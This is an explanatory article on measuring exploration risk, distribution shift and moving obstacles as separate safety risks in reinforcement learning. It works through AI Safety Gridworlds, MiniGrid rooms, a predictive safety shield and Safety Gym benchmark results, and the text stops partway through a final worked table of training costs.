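# Testing distribution shift, exploration and moving obstacles as separate safety risks in learned control

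## Three risks and what it means to test them separately

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, the training software scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the controller so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Such controllers can steer robots, drive cars or set drug doses, and a mistake in any of these jobs can do physical harm. Engineers often measure that harm with a single count of collisions or other unsafe events. The count is easy to collect, but it combines accidents that have quite different causes.

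A delivery robot might have three collisions, each with a different cause. In its first week in a warehouse, while it is still learning, it tries a shortcut between two shelves that is too narrow and scrapes one of them. After training, its owner sends it to a second warehouse with a polished floor, where the braking distance that worked on rough concrete is too short, and it slides into a wall. Back in the first warehouse, it brakes too late and hits a cart crossing its path, even though carts crossed its path at the same speeds throughout training. The remedy for the first collision is to limit what the robot may try while it learns, for the second to train it on more kinds of floor, and for the third to improve its prediction of where things are going. Nobody could choose among these remedies from a log that shows only three collisions.

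The scraped shelf is an example of exploration risk, which refers to violations that a controller commits while it is still learning, in an environment whose rules stay the same. A violation is any event or time step that breaks a stated safety condition. The polished floor is a distribution shift, a change in at least one of the rules that generate what happens to the robot. The cart is a dynamic obstacle, an obstacle that moves during a run. Whether a moving obstacle is also a distribution shift depends on what the robot encountered in training, and this causes a good deal of confusion.

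### Reward, cost and the budget

A controller's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. The standard model of the world in which a policy acts is the Markov decision process (MDP). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probabilities of the next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from a reset to an end point. For the delivery robot, an episode might be one trip from the loading bay to a shelf. The state would include the positions of the robot and the carts, and the reward might be ten points for a delivered parcel minus a small penalty for every second of the trip.

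A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number, the cost, which the environment returns for unsafe steps and keeps apart from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed CMDPs as the common language for work on safe exploration. Their paper introduced OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for measuring how well agents respect safety constraints while they train. The objective in their experiments is:

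$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big) \le d$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and the cost at step t, and T is the last step of the episode. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over many episodes, and d is the cost budget, which a human picks. In these experiments the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so the sum on the right counts unsafe steps.

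A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for every collision. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can check before training what size of penalty will produce the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small gives an unsafe robot, and one that is too large may give a robot that learns nothing. They also object that a fixed penalty ignores the requirement to be safe during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy. With a budget, the designer doesn't have to guess how many parcels a collision is worth, but must still define a collision properly. Critics of the approach point out that a badly designed cost function still gives an unsafe agent.

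The budget limits the average cost per episode. With d set to 25, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth meets it exactly. Stricter variants exist, such as a cap on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a set level. For the study of exploration, the more important gap is that the formula constrains only the final policy. A training run can go through thousands of policies that break the budget before it finds one that meets it.

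Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write out the missing requirement. Let π with the subscript n be the policy that the robot runs in episode n, let f* be the true behaviour of its world, and let J with the subscript c be the expected total cost of an episode. Then they require:

$$J_c(\pi_n, f^*) \le d \quad \text{for every } n = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

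This is a much harder demand, because the robot has to meet it before it knows f*. Without some assumption about f*, nobody can certify any policy as safe. Vignola and colleagues therefore start from a rough model with a known maximum error, and they assume that at least one policy stays within the budget in every world that the model allows. Even then, their guarantee holds only with high probability. The policy changes from one episode to the next, but f* has no episode number because the world stays the same. The inequality therefore describes exploration risk without distribution shift.

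### Where the separation comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the usual reference for treating exploration and distribution shift as different problems. It lists five research problems about accidents and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Under "safe exploration", the robot should experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Under "robustness to distributional shift", the concern is that strategies it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

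Amodei and colleagues group exploration and distribution shift together because in both, the designer has specified the right objective, and the harm comes from decisions based on poor or insufficient data, or on a model that is too simple. The remedies they discuss are mostly different. For exploration, they suggest practice in simulation, human demonstrations, and free experimentation only where the system could recover from even the worst action. For distribution shift, they want a system that often performs well on the new distribution and can detect when it is performing badly.

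Moving obstacles are not on the list of five. That seems reasonable, since they can cause accidents even when the policy is fully trained and the environment is familiar. They are difficult to avoid because the safe action depends on where the obstacle will be a moment later, which a single snapshot of its position does not show. Safety Gym includes fast-moving obstacles, which Ray and colleagues call gremlins, that the robot must avoid. Because gremlins are present throughout training, their motion alone is not a distribution shift.

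In practice exploration and shift often arrive together. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, worked with a robot arm that trains in simulation and then goes on learning in the real world. The real world differs from the simulator, which is a shift, and the arm keeps updating its policy, which brings exploration risk. Their answer is to limit the force of the motors. They assume that the worst possible damage grows in proportion to the torque limit, and they keep the product of violation probability and torque limit below a fixed damage budget:

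$$p_u \, T_{\text{lim}} \le D_{\text{safe}}$$

The arm starts out weak, and the algorithm raises its torque limit as the predicted violation probability falls. At a probability of one half, the limit is a fifth of what it would be at one tenth. This is a sensible way to stop an arm from breaking things, and it works without anyone knowing why a particular violation happened. But it can't identify the cause, because a wrong simulator and a bad policy update both raise the violation probability.

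### Motion is not the same as shift

A precise account of shift needs a list of the things that can change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, get one by taking apart a single step. The environment is in a state s, the controller receives an observation o and takes an action a, the environment moves to the next state s′, and a reward r follows. The joint probability of all this is a product of five factors:

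$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\; p(o \mid s)\; p(a \mid s,o)\; p(s' \mid s,a)\; p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

The observation is missing from the last two factors because, given the state and the action, what the robot saw makes no difference to where it ends up or what it earns. In the warehouse, the factors come to this:

- $p(s)$ is the rule for starting an episode: where the robot stands and how the shelves are arranged. Every later state comes out of the previous transition, so this factor has a rule of its own only at the reset. A new floor plan that stays fixed during the episode belongs here.
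- $p(o \mid s)$ is the rule that turns the state into sensor readings. Tilting the camera changes it, even though the warehouse is exactly as it was.
- $p(a \mid s,o)$ is the choice of action. It depends on the policy's parameters, which learning alters, and also on the hardware and software that run the policy. Only a change in the hardware or software counts as a shift here, for example if an engineer rounds the numbers in the network to fit a cheaper chip.
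- $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the transition rule. It covers the grip of the floor, the weight of the parcel and the way the carts move.
- $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ is the scoring rule. Doubling the points for a delivery changes it.

A distribution shift is a difference in at least one of these rules between two situations. New data alone does not count as a shift. A robot that learns to prefer another corridor will see shelves it has rarely seen before, but Wibowo and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases because the change comes from the robot's learning.

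Suppose a cart moves one cell per step along a fixed route. Its position is part of the state, so the state keeps changing, but the rule "move the cart one cell along the route" stays the same. If that rule applies in both training and the test, there is no shift. If the cart instead moves randomly or two cells at a time in the test, the transition rule has changed, and that is a shift. It is also a shift if an obstacle that stood still in training starts to move afterwards, which is the change Wibowo and colleagues use in their gridworld experiment.

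The same reasoning applies to any kind of variety. Safety Gym rearranges its obstacles at the start of every episode, but it draws each arrangement from the same distribution, so a new layout is not a shift. Leike and colleagues test for shift by moving a bridge over a lava lake by one cell. They stress that the agent must not train on many variants of the lake, because the test would then lie within the training distribution. Telling whether a scene is a shift therefore requires knowing the agent's training history.

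The factorisation has a factor for reward but none for cost, which is a gap for safety testing. If a tester raises the required distance between robot and shelf from ten centimetres to twenty, the violation count goes up even though all five rules stay the same. A tester comparing violation counts therefore has to keep the definition of a violation fixed too.

### The comparison that isolates each risk

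To measure exploration risk, leave the environment alone and count violations from the first learning step to the last. Ray and colleagues want the count to cover all of the agent's actual experience, including what happens outside separate test episodes, and they turn it into a cost rate by dividing the total cost by the number of steps. The count also needs a reference point, I would argue the most neglected part of the design

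Even a finished policy will occasionally hit a cart. Running the final policy for the same number of steps as training, with learning switched off, gives an estimate of how many collisions would happen without learning. Collisions during training beyond that number can be attributed to learning.

To measure the effect of a shift, an evaluator freezes the policy, so that its parameters no longer change, and tests it first in the nominal environment, meaning the unaltered training environment, and then again with one rule changed. Wibowo and colleagues reproduce such results for a simulated running robot from a benchmark called Robust Gymnasium. A policy trained without noise received a total reward of 5,751 in a clean test. Random noise of standard deviation 0.10 on its observations reduced the reward to 901, a loss of 84 per cent. Noise of the same standard deviation on its actions reduced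 it to 3,790, a loss of 34 per cent. These figures measure reward, not violations, but the design is right because it uses the same policy throughout and alters one rule per test. The results do not prove that sensor faults are worse than motor faults, because equal standard deviations need not be equally strong disturbances.

One comparison in the same results does not isolate a shift. Noise on the reward was present in training but not in the test, so the total of 6,812 comes from a different policy. Although the noise appears to help, this total cannot show how a frozen policy responds to a changed reward.

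The tester has to make the change on purpose, because the robot's observations may not reveal it. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, seven episodes in ten begin with the agent on the left, and its camera shows the correct side. After the change, only three in ten begin there, and the camera image is flipped. The agent sees "left" at the start of seven episodes in ten both before and after, although two rules have changed. When two rules change together, the tester also cannot tell how much each contributed or whether they interact.

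To measure the risk from moving obstacles, an experimenter can build two versions of the same scene, with the same number, size and starting places of obstacles. The obstacles stand still in one version and move in the other, and they must move the same way in the test as in training. A single policy can train and be tested on both versions, but its training is then split between them. Alternatively, a separate policy can train on each version, but part of any difference may then come from luck in training, so each version needs several training runs. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) examined how many runs a reliable comparison takes in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots. They found that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and they chose to use ten.

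### Two common misreadings

An easy mistake with moving obstacles is to train on still ones and test on moving ones. Collisions go up, and the experimenter concludes that the policy cannot handle moving obstacles. But the motion was new to the policy, so the test measured a shift in the transition rule. With practice, the same robot might have dodged the carts perfectly well. The four possible combinations are:

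| | Test with still obstacles | Test with moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Training with still obstacles | Baseline | Shift: the motion is new |
| Training with moving obstacles | Shift: the stillness is new | Moving obstacles, no shift |

The comparison for moving obstacles is between the baseline and the bottom right cell. Comparing the cells in the top row, with one frozen policy, gives the effect of the shift. The bottom left cell is also a shift because the transition rule has changed, even though removing the motion probably makes the task easier. A shift does not have to be harmful to meet the definition.

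With exploration, the common mistake is to take a low cost at the end of training as evidence that the learning was safe. Vignola and colleagues say that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only at convergence, once learning has settled, and Held and colleagues say the same of penalty methods. A reader who stopped at the main results of Tomilin and colleagues could make this mistake, because those results describe the final policy and are averaged over 128 test episodes after 500 million training steps. The paper counts a policy as safe if its cost per episode stays below 25, and it covers violations during training in an appendix.

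How much this matters depends on where training takes place. In a simulator a violation hurts nobody, and the cost of the final policy may be all a user needs to know. Ray and colleagues expect that simulators will fall short for tasks that involve people, and that more training will therefore move into the real world, where every violation is an actual accident. For example, two robots might each train there for 1,000 episodes. One has a cost of 10 in every episode, and the other has a cost of 200 per episode for the first 500 episodes and 10 after that. Their final policies look equally safe, but the first robot has accumulated a total cost of 10,000 and the second 105,000.

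## Gridworlds: one small test for each risk

A gridworld is a board of square cells on which a simulated agent moves one cell at a time. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a suite of gridworlds, none larger than ten by ten. Its lava world environment tests for distribution shift, and its island navigation environment tests for exploration risk. The learning algorithms in those tests are old, but other researchers still copy the environment designs.

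The two environments share most of their rules. The agent can move left, right, up or down, and it stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. It loses one point for every step and earns 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Testers judge the agent by the same score it learns from, whereas some other environments in the suite have a second score, hidden from the agent, for studying badly specified rewards.

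### Lava world

Lava world is the moved-bridge test from the previous section. The bridge stays in one place throughout training, but in the test it is randomly placed one cell higher or lower. Stepping into the lava gives a negative reward and ends the episode, as Leike, Krakovna and Orseau explain in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (2017), a short companion post.

Of the five factors, only $p(s)$, the rule for starting an episode, has changed, because the lava does not move during an episode. The agent's observation is a table of numbers with one entry for each cell, so it includes the bridge's new position.

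The agent can fail because training on a single layout gives it no reason to use what it sees. A fixed list of moves earns exactly as much reward as a policy that first looks for the bridge. If the agent trained on hundreds of lakes with the bridge in different rows, a fixed list of moves would often end in the lava, and the agent would have to learn to find the bridge. Its test score would then measure how well it reads a familiar kind of map, rather than how it responds to a change that training didn't prepare it for.

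Leike and colleagues tested two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. A2C adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly and learns only from what its current policy does. Rainbow estimates the future reward of each action and also learns from a store of its latest 10,000 transitions. They trained each algorithm 20 times with different random seeds, for 1 million steps each time, and then removed the worst 25 per cent of the runs. In the lava world test, Rainbow had a mean return (total reward per episode) of -72.5, and A2C had -78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the entire episode.

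Returns this low follow from the rules, even though reaching the goal earns 50 points. An agent that reaches the goal in eight steps, for example, gets 50 − 8 = 42. One that pushes against a wall until time runs out gets −100, and one that falls into the lava after three steps loses three points plus the lava penalty.

Very different behaviour can produce the same mean return. If no agent ever touched the lava, Rainbow's -72.5 would require about 81 per cent of episodes to run out of time and 19 per cent to reach the goal. If the lava penalty is 50 points and no agent ever reached the goal, about 59 per cent falls into the lava and 41 per cent timeouts would give the same mean. More than half of the episodes would include a violation in the second case, compared with none in the first. The description of the agents' behaviour confirms that both kinds of failure occurred, but their proportion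 can't be calculated from the mean return.

The score also doesn't reward caution. In the notes to their code, Leike and colleagues ask how an agent can "detect and adapt to" a changed distribution. An agent that noticed the moved bridge and stayed by a wall until the end would get -100, the same as one that was stuck. Lava world isolates a shift, since it changes one rule after training and has no moving obstacles. But it measures lost reward, and a safety tester would want to count the falls separately.

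### Island navigation

The agent in island navigation is a robot that has to walk to a goal on an island. Water breaks the robot and ends the episode. Besides the map, the agent receives a number, $c(s)$, which is its distance from the nearest water cell, counted in horizontal and vertical moves. The requirement is:

$$c(s_t) > 0 \quad \text{at every step } t, \text{ including every step of training}$$

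In the previous section c was a cost, but here it is a safety margin, so a high value is good. This condition is stricter than a CMDP budget because it allows no averaging.

Each move takes the robot one cell, so its distance from the water can fall by at most one. Every move is therefore safe at a distance of two or more, but at a distance of one the wrong move ends in the water. A learner that used this number could experiment freely inland and take care only at the shore.

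Neither algorithm has a mechanism for using it. Both eventually solve the task, but Leike and colleagues report that each stepped into the water more than 100 times before doing so. Random moves explain much of this. Rainbow starts by moving entirely at random and reduces the share of random moves to 1 per cent over 900,000 steps. In a cell with water on one side, a random choice among the four moves has a one in four chance of ending in the water.

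The design is a good test of exploration risk because the island stays the same, nothing on it moves, and steps into the water are counted during learning. With real hardware, each of those steps would ruin a robot.

The count lacks the reference point recommended in the previous section, which is how often the finished policy enters the water with learning switched off. This matters less here than it would elsewhere because the island doesn't change, so a policy that reliably reaches the goal should hardly ever end up in the water. The bigger gap is that "more than 100" has no denominator. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so a million steps contain at least 10,000 episodes, and entering the water in 100 of those 10,000 would be a much better record than doing so in 100 of the first 200. Later benchmarks address this by reporting a cost rate.

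### Dropping the worst runs

Leike and colleagues removed the worst quarter of their runs because A2C is unstable. Its policy sometimes loses its randomness too early and stops improving, and a few such runs make the averages very noisy. Dropping these runs is defensible when comparing how well two algorithms learn, but it is harder to accept in a safety test because the worst runs are often the ones the tester most needs to see.

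Excluding bad runs from the average is a bigger problem in island navigation than in lava world. A developer who trains 20 controllers in a simulator can discard five bad ones before anybody uses them. The remaining lava world runs therefore resemble what a careful developer would deploy, as long as the choice relies only on training results. Island navigation tests safety during training itself. By the time a developer can tell that a run is bad, its robots are already in the water, and excluding the run would leave those failures out of the average.

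It is also unclear how much the selection affects the lava world figures. The paper describes them as averages over all seeds, but its learning curves average only the 15 remaining runs. If the test figures leave out the other five runs, and all five would have scored -100, Rainbow's mean would drop from -72.5 to -79.4. The conclusion would stay the same because the agents fail the test even with their worst runs removed, though the same selection would have made a good result far less convincing.

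### Three small rooms in MiniGrid

MiniGrid, a popular library of gridworlds documented by the Farama Foundation, has a small room for each of the three risks. In all three, the agent can turn left, turn right or go forward, and it sees a seven-by-seven window of cells.

Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift* closely resembles lava world. The agent starts in the top-left corner and must avoid lava to reach the goal in the top-right corner. The room has two slightly different variants, so a tester can train an agent on one and test it on the other. The stated aim is to test the ability to generalise.

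*NAVIX* (Pignatelli, Lange and colleagues, 2024), a later rewrite of MiniGrid for faster hardware, lists the two variants as 6 by 6 and 8 by 8 cells. If the code matches the list, switching between variants changes the size of the room as well as the lava, and a tester couldn't tell which of the two caused a drop in the score.

Farama Foundation's *Lava Gap* can be used to test exploration. The agent has to pass through a narrow gap in a strip of lava to reach the opposite corner, and touching the lava ends the episode with zero reward. Farama recommends the environment for studying "safety and safe exploration". It has the necessary danger, but no separate cost signal and no equivalent of the distance from the water. Testers can still measure exploration risk if they count falls into the lava from the first training step, because the final success rate alone measures only ordinary learning.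 The lava can also be replaced with a different barrier, which leaves the agent the simpler task of finding the opening. Training in both versions would help separate the difficulty of finding the way from the effect of the lava.

Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* is a room that is empty except for moving obstacles. Hitting one ends the episode with a penalty. The foundation describes the room as useful for testing how mobile robots avoid moving obstacles under partial observability, where the agent does not see the whole state. This combines two difficulties, so a collision may happen because the agent misjudged where an obstacle was going or because the obstacle was outside its view. The listed versions range from 5 by 5 to 16 by 16 cells, but none keeps the obstacles still. The obstacles also move during training, so there is no distribution shift. However, without a matching room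 of still obstacles, nobody can tell how many collisions the motion causes.

Researchers also use this room simply as a hard learning task. *DYSTIL* (Wang, McKeown and Ying, 2025) uses a large language model to write strategies for a learning agent and includes the room among its test tasks. Its main measure is the success rate, so a collision and a timeout count as the same failure.

The reward rules of these rooms cause a similar problem. For success, MiniGrid pays:

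$$r = 1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{maximum steps}}$$

With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that arrives after 10 gets 0.91, and one that arrives after 90 gets 0.19. A policy that responds to a shift by taking a long, safe detour therefore loses reward without a single fall. Pignatelli and colleagues object to the formula for another reason. The reward depends on the number of steps, which is not part of the state, whereas most algorithms assume that state and action are enough to determine it. They suggest that this may cast doubt on earlier MiniGrid results, and NAVIX pays a flat 1 for reaching the goal. It also treats lava differently:

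| Room | Timeout | Fall or collision in MiniGrid | Fall or collision in NAVIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dist Shift | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| Lava Gap | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0 | -1 | -1 |

In MiniGrid's two lava rooms, an agent gets the same reward for dying in the lava as for running out of time, so one that hasn't yet found the goal gains nothing by avoiding the lava. In NAVIX, it does gain by avoiding the lava, so the number of falls during training may differ between the two libraries, even though they are supposed to contain the same rooms. The simplest remedy is to record how every episode ended.

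### A shield, and a gate that opens

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) used the lava world design to test a shield, a separate component that checks each action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Their grids measure 6 by 6 or 7 by 7 cells. As in lava world, the agent trains on one layout and is then tested on another.

Dyna-Q keeps a table with a value $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, which estimates the total future reward. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it corrects the entry:

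$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate α, here 0.1, sets how much of that difference is added to the table, and the discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Dyna-Q also stores the outcome of each action. In this experiment, it uses these stored outcomes to make ten more updates to the table after every real step.

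An ordinary shield substitutes a fallback action, here "stop", only when the agent is about to do something unsafe. The predictive shield checks N steps further ahead. If the agent's preferred route is unsafe within that horizon, the algorithm copies the nearby part of the table and trains the copy, leaving the original unchanged. The shield corrects every unsafe move during this training. The agent then takes one step according to the copy, and the procedure starts again.

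Jin and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never violates the safety condition if it starts in a safe state. The proof assumes that somebody has supplied a correct safety controller, which lists the safe actions in every state. The absence of collisions is thus a premise of the experiments more than a result. What they measure is whether the agent still reaches the goal, and how quickly. In one test, new obstacles fill four cells across the best route. In the other, a gate that was always open in training is closed until the third time step. The figures below are the number of steps taken divided by the smallest possible number, averaged over six starting cells:

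| Agent | New obstacles | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q without a shield | collides | collides |
| Dyna-Q retrained in the test layout | 1.000 | 1.354 |
| Shield that only stops the agent | gets stuck | 1.000 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | gets stuck | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |

The obstacle test includes a distribution shift, but its obstacles don't move. With one extra step of lookahead, the agent finds a way past instead of going round in circles. A second extra step of lookahead shortens the route only slightly and raises the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

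The comparison with the unshielded agent is less fair than it looks. In lava world the agent sees the entire grid, but in the obstacle test it observes only its own coordinates, so it can't see the new obstacles and follows its old route into them. The shielded agent has a safety controller that already takes the obstacles into account. Jin and colleagues conclude that their approach is robust to distribution shifts without additional training, but this holds only for shifts that someone has already entered into the safety controller. The fairer comparison is between the two kinds of shield, which work from the same safety information. The predictive shield does clearly better in the obstacle test.

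The gate test combines a shift with a change during the episode. The gate never moves in training. In the test it starts closed, which is a new layout, and then opens at the third step, which is a new transition rule. This is the top right cell of the table in the previous section, where the agent trains with a still obstacle and meets a moving one. Measuring the effect of the closed gate alone would require a test in which it never opens. To measure the effect of the motion alone, the gate would have to open at the third step in training too.

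The gate's motion is also unusually benign because the gate can only move out of the agent's way, whereas a cart can roll into a robot's path. The shield that only stops the agent gets a perfect score because the agent waits at the gate and walks through when it opens. From the start that the paper illustrates, the retrained agent walks around and takes 13 steps, four more than the agent with the predictive shield. The retrained agent takes longer because its state contains its position but not the time, so it can't learn to wait for two steps and then go. Jin and colleagues point out that the result depends on the timing. If the gate stayed closed until the seventh step or later, the detour would be better, and the simple shield would keep the agent waiting until the gate opened.

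They are frank about obstacles that move freely. Their method does not guarantee the best route among them, and safety would require the shield to avoid every cell that an obstacle might reach. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step can reach this many cells within k steps:

$$1 + 4(1 + 2 + \dots + k) = 2k^2 + 2k + 1$$

For k = 3 that is 25 cells, so one obstacle would close off more than half of the grid, which has 36 or 49 cells.

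### How far a small test reaches

Leike and colleagues defend gridworlds on the grounds that they make the learning problem simple and limit confounding factors. Gridworlds do limit confounding from the environment. If the bridge moves by one cell and the score collapses, friction or a dirty camera cannot be the cause. But a small grid does not remove confounding from the measurements, such as a return that mixes falls with timeouts, or from a comparison in which one agent has more information than the other. It does make such problems easier to find, since a reader can work through an episode by hand.

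AI Safety Gridworlds also concedes that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists. For example, it describes two ways to pass the lava world test. An agent can look for the bridge and adapt, or it can ignore its surroundings and follow the route that stays furthest from the lava in the training layout. Both agents might survive if the bridge shifted by one cell. If it shifted by three, the agent that doesn't look could walk into the lava, and its test score would not have revealed this risk.

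A failure should be more informative than a pass. Leike and colleagues suggest treating gridworlds as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that is unsafe in such a simple environment is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. This argument is convincing for island navigation. A2C and Rainbow ignore the distance from the water, and a bigger world, even the 30 by 30 grid that Wibowo and colleagues use, would not give them a way to use it. The argument is less convincing for lava world, where the agents fail after training on a single layout. The same algorithm might cope well with a moved bridge after training on more varied layouts, so the failure may be due as much to the training data as to the algorithm.

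## Safety Gym: counting violations during learning

Ray and colleagues published Safety Gym in November 2019. It relates violations to the number of training steps, which the island navigation count did not. Its simulated robots also move continuously instead of from cell to cell on a grid, so accidents can come from bad steering as well as from a bad route.

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one motor for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with a motor each and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls per leg, so it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else. Each robot can be given one of three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions, pressing a series of highlighted buttons, or pushing a box to a series of goals.

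Five kinds of element can be unsafe. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, but doing so counts as a violation. Vases are fragile objects that it must not touch or move, pillars are large fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving obstacles. In the button task, pressing a wrong button is also unsafe.

Safety Gym combines three robots with three tasks, and each of the nine combinations has three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and tests whether an algorithm can learn the task. Level 1 has some unsafe elements and level 2 has many. The 18 environments at levels 1 and 2 make up the safety benchmark. The layout changes with every episode, so a robot can't rely on a memorised route.

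For each run, Ray and colleagues track the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost budget is 25 per episode, so a run that just meets the budget on average has a cost rate of 0.025. At that rate, Point and Car would each take 250,000 unsafe steps in their 10 million steps of training, and Doggo would take 2.5 million in its 100 million, which is too many for training a real robot.

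Ray and colleagues prefer cost rate to total cost because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, though they call this choice "potentially controversial". They count all costs, not only those above the budget, because equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk.

### How the algorithms respond to cost

Two of the five algorithms that Ray and colleagues tested, PPO and TRPO, learn from the reward alone. Both limit how far a single update can change the policy. Their Lagrangian versions subtract the cost from the reward, with a weight λ (the Lagrange multiplier) that changes during training:

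$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, J with the subscript r or c is the expected return or cost of an episode, and d is the budget. In practice the algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm averages their cost.
2. The algorithm raises λ if the average is above the budget and lowers it if the average is below, but never to less than zero.
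3. It updates the policy to earn more reward minus λ times cost.

The second step is $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d))$, where η sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose η is 0.01, the budget is 25 and λ starts at zero. A run might then go like this:

| Batch | Average cost | Cost minus budget | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | +50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 55 | +30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 35 | +10 | 0.90 |
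| 4 | 20 | −5 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 10 | −15 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 15 | −10 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 30 | +5 | 0.65 |

The multiplier λ adds up past excesses, so it keeps rising through batch 3 even though the cost is already falling. By batch 4 the robot is within its budget, but λ is still close to its peak and pushes the cost down to 10, which is lower than necessary and probably reduces the reward. Then λ falls and the cost rises above the budget again.

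This answers one of Ray and colleagues' objections to a fixed penalty, since nobody has to guess its size in advance. But the algorithm finds the right size through violations. If λ starts at zero, it can't rise until the robot has exceeded the budget.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to look ahead instead. Before each update it estimates how the cost would change, and among the small updates available it picks the one with the most reward for which

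$$\text{current cost} + \text{predicted change in cost} \le d$$

If these predictions were exact and the first policy were safe, every policy in the run would stay within the budget. In practice, the predictions are approximations based on a limited batch of data.

The 2019 results below are averaged over the 18 environments and three random seeds, and all figures are relative to PPO. "Violation" is the amount by which the final cost exceeds the budget.

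| Algorithm | Final return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian agents almost met the budget, but they earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. CPO kept most of PPO's return but also more than half of its excess cost. This surprised Ray and colleagues, who attribute it to approximation errors in CPO. They also warn that they tuned each algorithm by hand and may not have found its best settings. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0, so its low violation there means little, because a robot that makes no progress meets few hazards.

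The cost rates are easy to misread because, unlike the violation score, they don't subtract the budget. If PPO's cost rate in some environment were 0.1, a run that sat exactly on the budget from start to finish would have a cost rate of 0.25 relative to PPO's. So although TRPO-Lagrangian had a relative cost rate of 0.265 over training and a violation score near zero at the end, these figures don't prove that the learning itself was dangerous.

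### What later benchmarks changed

Safety Gym depended on software whose maintainers stopped updating it after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) moved the tasks to a current physics engine and added two more robots, camera-only tasks and tasks for several agents. They ran 16 algorithms across 54 environments. Their main tables give the final return and the final cost relative to the limit, but no cost rate. PPO-Lagrangian finished within the cost limit in 14 of the 20 navigation tasks listed there, and CPO in 8. PPO-Lagrangian also ranked above CPO in the 2019 results.

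Ji and colleagues also found that the cost oscillated around the limit during training with both algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian, which had the better final record, spent more of its training than CPO both far above the limit and far below it. A variant called PID-Lagrangian reduces these swings. It sets the penalty using the current excess and the cost's rate of change, as well as the sum of past excesses, so it can lower the penalty before the cost drops too far. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, it earned about the same reward during training as PPO-Lagrangian and was strongly unsafe less often.

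In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) built seven safe algorithms on TRPO, with the same network sizes and training procedure, so that differences in the results would come from the safety mechanism. They report final return, final cost and cost rate for 45 combinations of robot, task and obstacle. Lagrangian methods were again the safest overall, but they gave up the most reward on complicated robots. CPO and a close relative kept the reward but were less safe on those robots.

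This is probably partly because Zhao and colleagues set the target cost to zero, which no algorithm achieved reliably. A cost can't be negative, so with a target of zero the update rule above can raise λ but never lower it. The penalty then keeps growing as long as the robot has any accidents.

### Ten times the damage, the same final cost

Suppose four robots train in Safety Gym, and each finishes with a cost of 20 per episode, inside the budget of 25:

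| Run | Cost per episode during training | Episodes | Total cost | Cost rate | Excess over the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 throughout | 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.020 | 0 |
| B | 380 for the first 5,000 episodes, then 20 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.200 | 1,800,000 |
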